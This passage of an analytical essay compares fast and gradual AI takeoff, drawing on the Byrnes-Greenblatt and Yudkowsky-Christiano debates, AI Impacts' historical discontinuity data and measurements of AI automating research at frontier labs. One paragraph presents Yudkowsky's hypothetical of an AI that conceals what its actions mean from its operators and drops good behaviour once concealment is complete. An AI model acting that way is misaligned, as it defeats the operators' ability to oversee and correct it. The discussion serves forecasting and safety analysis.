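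He also asks what would slow the new AI down. A smooth takeoff requires an obstacle that takes a long time to remove and that allows an AI to be impressive but not superhuman, even after hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt answers that it would take time to get from a very inefficient algorithm to one as efficient as the brain. Until then, progress would also depend on how quickly developers could get more chips.

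| Question | Byrnes | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Will language models lead to human-level AI? | No | About 65% likely, if human-level AI arrives before 2035 |
| What hardware would a new kind of AI first need? | Between one gaming card and about ten H100s | Probably a very large cluster |
| What could it do before it was superhuman? | Very little that language models couldn't | Large parts of AI research |
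| How long would takeoff last? | Zero to two years | About six months to a few years, possibly a decade |

The two estimates of takeoff's length overlap, so the main disagreement is about what would exist beforehand. Greenblatt sees about a 3 per cent chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from something unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years, so his scenario could happen even if this narrower one didn't.

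Greenblatt also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, because Christiano's view predicts it and the sudden view predicts almost nothing about it. He would shift the odds by about two to one, which would lower a 50 per cent chance of the sudden view to 33 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance only to 90.

### One insight or many

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions between 2008 and 2011, Yudkowsky thought that about ten deep insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and possibly only one or two important ones. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind as clever as a human's. Hanson thought that powerful insights into the design of minds were rare, and that AI mostly advanced when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods on a larger scale.

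People who have since revisited the debate disagree about who did better. Hanson was closer on compute, because the most capable systems have needed enormous amounts of it. An algorithm for intelligence that would run on an old desktop may still exist, but nobody has produced one.

Hanson was also right that AI designs would converge. Yudkowsky had expected projects to use such different designs that one project's improvements wouldn't work in another's. Almost all language models now use the same type of network, the Transformer, so an improvement to one usually works in others. This is a problem for a small team with a simple idea, because rivals could quickly copy the idea if it leaked. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work.

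Yudkowsky predicted more accurately than Hanson how general a simple design could be. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson acknowledged that relatively simple designs had performed impressively across a wide range of tasks. But he noted that these systems did essentially nothing to improve themselves, and that the best system was not much better than the second or third best.

Researchers have since tried to work out how many ideas produced this progress. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from that period by removing them from small models, and found that together they explained less than a factor of 10. The group's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic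 Progress in AI* (MIT FutureTech), attributes most of the total gain to innovations that help more as compute increases.

Byrnes identifies two of these. One is the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The other is a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against the amount of training data. A single idea can look like years of progress. Suppose the Transformer was 5 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 50 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. The usual way of measuring would then show a tenfold improvement, even if nobody had changed the algorithm in between.

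Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. He takes this as evidence that researchers soon get close to the best results possible with an idea, and therefore that a new kind of AI would mature quickly. He doesn't consider it very strong evidence, and says he is far from an expert on training language models.

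The same history makes the sudden takeoff in Byrnes's scenario less likely. The Transformer was a fairly simple idea from a small team, but much of its advantage appeared only as companies used more compute. That took years, and there were useful systems at every stage. If a simple core of intelligence works the same way, discovering it would lead to a gradual takeoff. Byrnes's scenario requires an idea that shows nearly its full value on about ten chips.

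Language models also owe a lot to other work, including better data, training on people's ratings, longer reasoning and tools. Their history therefore includes one very important idea and many smaller contributions, so Hanson and Yudkowsky can each cite part of it as evidence. That history may not be a reliable guide to the next idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats gains that depend on scale as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from the past.

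Hanson was still sceptical in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He argued that technologies rarely advance in very large jumps or improve abilities broadly, and that projects rarely keep a powerful technology secret for long. Byrnes's scenario comes close to needing all three. But they aren't independent, because an insight into learning itself would probably cause a large jump for the same reason it was broadly useful. And if the whole takeoff lasted only a few months, the team might not need to keep its secret for long.

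### If AI researchers find the simple core

The two routes could merge if AI systems based on language models discovered the simple core themselves. Byrnes's range for when the new kind of AI will arrive starts in 2030. If language models can do AI research on their own by then, they will probably do most of the work of looking for the core.

In an invented example, a company has a hundred thousand AI researchers and a hundred thousand chips. Most of the AI researchers' ideas about language models need tests on many chips, but ideas about brain-like learning can often start with a toy problem on one chip, so the company tests thousands of these every week. One of these ideas leads to an algorithm that can learn almost anything. A full training run needs only ten chips, so the company can start ten thousand runs with different settings that same day. A few weeks later, the best of the new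 systems far surpasses the AI researchers that discovered the algorithm.

This begins as the research-driven route and ends with a jump. The low compute requirement helps the large company more than it would help a small team, because the company can run far more copies.

In response to the suggestion that language models will find the new algorithm, Byrnes says he expects them to remain helpful research tools, like Google or a software library. That prediction looks doubtful now that AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians could not. He also isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards.

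If intelligence has a simple core, that could affect how well other people can respond to its discovery. Christiano hopes that earlier, trustworthy AI systems will already have used up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that a dangerous AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, they might have fixed security holes in computers and taken the easy profits in financial markets. Byrnes replies that a superintelligence may find opportunities that earlier systems missed, such as an easy way into a computer network that seemed secure to every existing AI. He is probably right if the jump in ability is large enough, but earlier AI could still help people notice the discovery, test the new system and decide whether to run it.

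Greenblatt's estimates suggest that this combination deserves serious attention. He tentatively gives about a 10 per cent chance of a sudden jump, worth at least two years of AI progress, happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20 per cent chance of one happening at any time before AI is vastly superhuman. These figures imply that such a jump is about as likely to happen after AI can fully automate the research as before.

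## How often technologies jump: the AI Impacts study

People who expect a sudden takeoff and people who expect a gradual one both appeal to the history of technology. Yudkowsky often cites nuclear weapons, while Hanson compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which took decades. Anyone can pick examples that suit them, so AI Impacts collected a larger set of cases and measured them all the same way. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, ships, explosives and chess programs.

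### How the researchers found and measured jumps

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for suggestions, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion they tried, they looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. They set many suggestions aside because they couldn't find the data, and had not finished looking into about fifty. They also left out measures that would jump for trivial reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one author's street around the time her household discovered which shop sold it cheapest.

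They measured a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / yearly progress before − years since the old record

Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. Where a trend had grown by a roughly constant percentage, the researchers used that growth rate instead. Because they subtracted the time that had passed, a field that made no progress for a century and then caught up with its old trend in one step did not count as having jumped.

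Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of over a hundred years. Some of these jumps may only reflect patchy data, so a researcher judged whether each was a clear break from an established trend, which AI Impacts calls a "robust" jump. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had a robust jump of over a hundred years, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
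|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
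| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

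Jumps this large are rare in any given year, at about 0.1 per cent per trend. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that they account for an average of 14 per cent of all progress. She says that large jumps turned out to be more common than she had thought.

### Superconductors and nuclear weapons

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record for this temperature was 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986, after rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year for decades. In 1987 a new material reached 93 kelvin. That 58-kelvin increase would have taken 141 years at the old rate, but it took one, so this was a jump of 140 years.

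After that, the record rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, 58 kelvin is only ten years of progress, so the size of a jump depends heavily on which trend one compares it with. Faster progress after a jump seems to be common. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She says this was a quick observation that needs checking.

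Explosives are usually rated by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years this figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years, or over 3,000 with a different fit to the earlier trend.

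The same page reports no clear jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, building one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average cost per ton was about $111,000 including development. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The estimates are rough, and cost per ton leaves out much of what made the bomb important. If an aircraft could carry ten tons of ordinary bombs, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken two thousand flights instead of one.

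Nuclear weapons are the best historical precedent for a sudden takeoff, but they don't much resemble the simple-program route. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so a small team could not have done it. The first bombs were also weak by later standards. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) reports that by 1960 nuclear weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT by weight, over a thousand times better than in 1945.

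Grace also points out that the usual comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is about the moment when a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. This is separate from the jump in explosive power, which came mainly from the enormous difference between nuclear and chemical energy. The change in reactivity is an analogy for self-improvement that suddenly takes off, while the jump in explosive power is an analogy for the discovery of a much better kind of AI, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

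### Where jumps happen

Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to its overall value. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its main job had a jump of over a hundred years.

The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun show why. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it, never filled its cargo holds, and lost money for years. The gun could fire a shell 25 miles up, but the shell was small and the barrel wore out quickly. Nobody had built such things earlier, probably because hardly anyone needed them. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that when people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for improvements and find plenty of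 small ones. Many companies now want more capable AI, which is a reason to expect fairly smooth progress in general ability.

Transatlantic flight is a more worrying precedent, because people did care about crossing the ocean quickly. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners reached only around 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been six years ahead of the trend. But an aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing, and none had that until 1919. By then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liner, so the Atlantic speed record jumped all at once, even though aeroplane speeds had improved gradually over the previous sixteen years.

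AI could jump in the same way if its abilities were of little use until it gained one more, such as reliable long-term memory. But anyone who followed the range of aeroplanes during those sixteen years could have seen the record coming. The simple-program route would have no such period of visible improvement.

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, with one notable point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend covered just two years.

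### Which way the selection effects push

The researchers deliberately looked for jumps, so 32 per cent is probably too high for technologies in general. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound.

Other parts of the method could instead make the study undercount jumps. The researchers studied some trends over only a short period, so they may have missed earlier or later jumps. A new record could count as a jump only if there were at least two earlier data points, which rules out abilities that nobody had before. The airspeed trend begins in 1903, for example, so the invention of the aeroplane could not count. This matters because a program that suddenly went from useless to powerful might be more like the first aeroplane than like a taller building.

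Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the first problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps, read a little about each, and judged for himself whether it had jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the jumps big, or 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 passed AI Impacts' stricter test, as he assumed, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

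Sempere suspects that his interest in jumps made him see too many. His assumption about the stricter test has some support, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of his technologies and found large robust jumps in three.

He raised his estimate of the probability that AI is the kind of technology that jumps to 30 per cent, though he admits that he did not do this "in a principled way". If AI is that kind of technology, he puts the chance of a jump at about 2 per cent a year. The overall chance of a jump within ten years is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 5.5 per cent. That figure covers any large jump in AI, including one at a big company, so the simple-program route could account for only part of it.

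In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considers the default chance of a large jump "quite low" for general AI. It finds the arguments that AI is an exception unconvincing, but doesn't rule them out.

### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's replies

These trends fit the argument in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* that somebody normally builds a slightly worse version first, and that the worse version is already valuable. Christiano argues that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it. That investor would have made enormous profits during those six months.

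Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on AI and future suffering, makes a similar point about reading. He argues that an AI that reads as well as a ten-year-old would come after one that reads as well as a six-year-old, so people would already know that machines could read before one started learning from all the world's books. Language models have not developed quite like children, since the same model can explain a legal judgment and then miss something obvious in a short story. But each generation has read better than the last, and people have used the weaker ones.

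Christiano applies the same reasoning to most of the proposed exceptions. Before there is an AI that is great at self-improvement, there will be one that is mediocre at it. The time needed to put AI to use will also pass through intermediate values as it falls from years to days. He also doubts that general AI depends on a missing "secret sauce", because key insights have played a fairly small part in earlier uses of AI.

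Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in September 2021, before a live discussion with Christiano. In the transcript, they agree that there will be earlier systems of some kind, but Yudkowsky objects that these may not matter. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these did not fly "80% slower". And a year before Bitcoin, he says, there was no currency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

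These examples show that most of the parts can be worth very little without the last one. But the first version that works is usually poor. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and Bitcoin took years to become important. The simple-program route needs a system that becomes overwhelmingly powerful soon after it first works, and of Yudkowsky's examples only nuclear weapons come close to that.

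He also argues that weaker AI might hardly affect the economy. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. He expects world output to grow at about its usual rate until a superhuman AI kills everyone. This argument is a serious problem for Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which depends on economic growth. It matters less for choosing between the two routes, because the weaker AIs would exist even if the law kept people from using them.

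An AI might also conceal what it can do. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean from its operators. It would expect to get caught if it misbehaved, so it would behave well, and its operators would be pleased. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would stop behaving well. Its operators would see a sudden change in behaviour, even though its ability had increased only slightly.

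Yudkowsky again compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, and thinks AI might be mediocre at improving itself for only a month, or an hour. Scott Alexander disagrees in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate. He points out that interns in some laboratories do a lot of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so there must be levels of ability at which an AI could do two-thirds of AI research but not all of it. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky's view requires a middle range of ability where better AI brings almost no extra benefit, and he sees no particular evidence for one.

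Yudkowsky again cites AlphaGo as a sudden jump. Christiano answers that too few people had been working on Go for progress to be gradual, and he expects fewer such surprises once AI attracts trillions of dollars. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a test, because both expected fairly steady progress until near the end. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025 and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores without solving the hardest problem. Christiano later confirmed that the prediction had come true.

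Yudkowsky had thought the result twice as likely as Christiano had, so by itself it doubles the odds in favour of the views behind his forecast. Christiano had said that such a win might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and by less if AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. But he warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been working on automated proofs. The winning systems were successors to widely used language models, so the result is better evidence that AI can progress quickly than that it can appear without capable predecessors.

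### How large a jump in machine learning would be

AI Impacts' measure works badly in a field that moves as fast as AI. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That is ten thousand times as much money, but at the rate of growth at the time it would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead, too little to qualify as even a moderate jump in the study.

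The same is true of better algorithms. The estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 is a factor of about 2.5 a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critique that would make the total about ten times smaller, which is still a doubling every year. A method that suddenly cut the compute needed by a factor of ten would equal 2.5 years of progress at the faster rate and 3.3 at the slower. Byrnes expects training a brain-like AI to take roughly 1,000 times less compute than training GPT-4 did, which would equal 8 to 10 years of progress.

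So Byrnes's breakthrough could happen and only just reach the study's threshold for a moderate jump, without reaching the hundred-year threshold. This makes the lack of such jumps in the chess and image-recognition trends weak evidence against it. Greenblatt's threshold of two years of AI progress is much more suitable.

Measurements of past innovations are also less certain than they appear from the totals. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements combined can yield less than the product of their separate effects. For example, two changes that each double efficiency might together only triple it if they partly fix the same fault. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm the comparison starts from.

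How much an innovation helps can depend on scale as well, as Gundlach and colleagues concluded about the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A language model's error tends to fall as a power of the compute *C* used to train it:

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

An innovation that only lowers *a* saves the same proportion of compute at every size, while one that raises *b* saves a larger proportion as models grow. If *b* rises from 0.05 to 0.06, an old-style model needs *C*^1.2 to match a new one trained with *C*. The saving therefore grows as *C*^0.2, or tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute. Several earlier studies had found that new designs barely change *b*, so whether innovations can raise it much is still an open question.

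If the saving grows with scale, a small team would see only a modest improvement, while a company that tried the same idea on a very large cluster could get the whole benefit at once. But companies test new ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones, so their staff would probably predict much of the benefit.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

A smooth trend in one measure can hide a jump in another. People often score language models by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each point in a text. In the comments on Alexander's summary, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity. The writer Gwern replied that GPT-3 had gained abilities that nobody predicted, and that no one could have known what perplexity a model would need to be useful. Such abilities,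 absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, are usually called *emergent*.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Progress looks steady when measured by single steps, but when measured only by completed tasks, it looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises rapidly. GPT-3's abilities also seemed to appear suddenly partly because it had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Anyone who compared the two skipped a wide range of sizes over which the abilities might have grown gradually.

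Yudkowsky thought Gwern's point supported his own view. He argued that even if the world ended abruptly, somebody could look back and find smooth underlying trends, but nobody knows in advance at what point on those trends the dangerous abilities appear. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in spending on AI, the jobs it does or any current benchmark, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something else if these were the wrong measures.

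A few important abilities could still arrive with little warning, because partial success at them isn't useful. A program that finds a correct proof 12 per cent of the time is already useful, since a proof checker can throw out the failures. But a program that runs a company properly 12 per cent of the time is not, and investors might ignore it until shortly before it became better than any human manager. The known examples, however, come from large models with weaker predecessors already in use, so they are weak evidence of what a small program could do.

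### An illustrative estimate

One way to estimate the chance of the simple-program route is to list what it requires and multiply the probabilities. The list below resembles Byrnes's scenario. The probabilities are only illustrative, with one set for a sceptic and one for someone sympathetic to the idea. Each probability assumes that the requirements above it are met.

| Condition | Sceptic | Sympathiser |
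|---|---|---|
| General intelligence has a simple core | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A small team finds it without visible precursors | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| It needs little compute | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It arrives before AI automates AI research | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All four | 0.6% | 13% |

The results differ by a factor of about 22, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three. The inputs differ most on the small team and the missing precursors, where the history of technology is most relevant and mostly supports the sceptic. The last input depends on how soon AI can do AI research by itself, and should be lower if that is only a few years away.

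Calculations like this can easily come out too low when people judge each condition separately, because meeting the earlier conditions may make the later ones much more likely. If a small team has already found the simple core and got it to work, it almost certainly didn't need a huge data centre. The sceptic's 0.3 for compute should then perhaps be 0.9, which triples the total to 1.8 per cent.

People also hesitate to give any condition a probability as high as 0.99. Ten conditions at 0.8 each have a combined probability of 11 per cent, and twenty have about 1 per cent, so dividing a story into more conditions makes it look less likely. Karnofsky made much the same objection to Tallinn's list of conditions in 2011. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about gradual takeoff. He says it needs a "weirdly specific" AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but can't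 improve itself or lead to anything better in that time.

Finally, the product leaves out the case in which a large company's AI researchers discover the simple core, so even if the simple-program route has a low probability, the probability of some kind of jump could be considerably higher.

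## AI doing AI research at the leading labs

The research-driven route begins when general AI systems can do the work of a human AI researcher. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic and finish many well-defined research tasks without help, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it has a system that could replace its researchers. The systems are weakest at deciding what to work on, and also fail at some difficult kinds of programming. The most thorough outside estimate implies that Anthropic's progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, though that figure is very uncertain.

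### The parts of the job

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn arithmetic faster if it were trained on easy problems before hard ones. Choosing that question over a hundred others is the first part of the job. The researcher then designs an experiment, perhaps training ten small models on the easy problems first and ten on the same problems in random order. Someone has to write the code, start the runs and watch for faults. If the first group scores three points higher, the researcher has to decide whether the difference is due to chance and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

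According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's new production code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025. One Anthropic engineer had not written a line of code in five months.

The results vary by type of work, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's findings from November. The company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks that involved complex inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. This may be because a fault in such software can make a model slightly slower or less accurate without causing an error message.

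In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI says that its staff still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause a system.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its total research work AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index for this, among other things. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 378 specific types. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each type, and a separate Claude model graded that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only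 supervise.

By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated or took a larger role in over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. The rise is very fast, but a model from the same family did the grading, and its grades might be too high. Claude's share of the work also needn't match its share of the value, since one good decision about what to try can matter more than a thousand routine tasks.

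Staff time has become a limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some employees now build tools to keep track of the agents, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise.

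### AlphaEvolve

Designing experiments is easiest to automate when the goal is clear and a computer can score every attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, works on problems of this kind. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of programs and uses a language model to change them, but it improves programs for other purposes instead of its own scaffold. It works as follows:

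1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program that scores any version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a promising earlier version from its archive and puts it in a prompt, along with some others for inspiration.
3. Google's Gemini language models propose changes. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
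4. A computer runs the new version and scores it, often starting with cheap tests so that bad versions fail early.
5. The new version goes into the archive with its scores, and the loop starts again.

One of the problems was how to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If the jobs on a machine use all its memory, any idle processors are useless until one of the jobs finishes. A better rule for assigning jobs leaves less capacity unusable, and Google could score each rule by simulating past workloads. AlphaEvolve found a short, readable rule that beat the existing one, and DeepMind reported that the new rule recovered a small share of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

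AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to divide up a large calculation that Google uses to train Gemini. This slightly shortened the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on, so an AI helped to produce its own successor.

Such gains tend to be small because they speed up only part of a training run. In a hypothetical run where one routine takes up a tenth of the time, cutting that routine's time by a fifth would shorten the whole run by 2 per cent. That could save a large company millions of dollars. But finishing training 2 per cent sooner doesn't make a model better at finding the next improvement, so such savings do little to keep a feedback loop going.

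People also chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. AlphaEvolve could search for a better way to place jobs because somebody had noticed that stranded capacity was a problem and worked out how to measure it.

### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's 40-hour week and AI makes it ten times faster. The same work now takes 22 hours, 2 for coding and 20 for everything else, so the researcher works 40/22, or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

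This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, shows that Anthropic's staff probably don't. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If every project needed code and other work in a fixed proportion, their code output could at most have doubled, because by then the other work would have filled the whole week. So they must be using code in place of some other work. For instance, a researcher might test all five versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best.

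Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa assumes is half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa also varies how easily code can replace other work and finds that this hardly changes the result.

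| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent on coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, only a very large speed-up in coding can explain the eightfold increase, and such a speed-up also frees a lot of time for that other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their week coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the increase.

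The eightfold figure is the weak point of this argument. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Kwa estimates that if Anthropic's code takes 1.83 times as many lines as before to do the same job, and if AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, the researchers' speed-up falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. The researchers may also be writing programs of little value. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have used AI to build a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other.

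Kwa settles on about 2.5, counting only the help that AI gives with coding, and notes that others at METR disagree. Progress in AI depends on compute for experiments as well as on researchers, so a further step is necessary. Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt, who took part in the argument over Byrnes's scenario:

speed of progress = (speed-up of research labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

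With the same compute, researchers who work 2.5 times as fast would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the simpler example, where coding became ten times as fast and the researcher 1.8 times as fast, progress would be only 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would require researchers to work 3.5 times as fast. These results are rough because the exponents are rough estimates.

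### Asking researchers and timing them

Researchers' own estimates are higher. When Anthropic surveyed staff in March 2026, the median respondent said AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts answers like this and suggests questioning employees who understand exactly what the different measures of speed-up mean. It says an effect that large would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

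Experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer on their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Kwa adds that the same developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The tools have improved a lot since then, but METR had trouble repeating the experiment. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who would have gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

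A gain in speed can differ from a gain in value too, as METR (2026) stresses in a survey of AI users. An engineer who uses AI to build a dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day is dozens of times faster at that task, but the dashboard may be worth very little if nobody would have built it by hand. A measure of speed can also miss the value of a difficult project that nobody would have attempted without AI. Another METR team reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions (METR, 2026).

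Counting the hours agents work has similar problems. In September, OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human working day. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents ran, not how many experiments succeeded. Hours an agent spends on the wrong bug count the same as productive hours.

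METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training language models run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is better evidence than a survey, but it comes from one task with a clear score. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

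### Benchmarks that have become too easy

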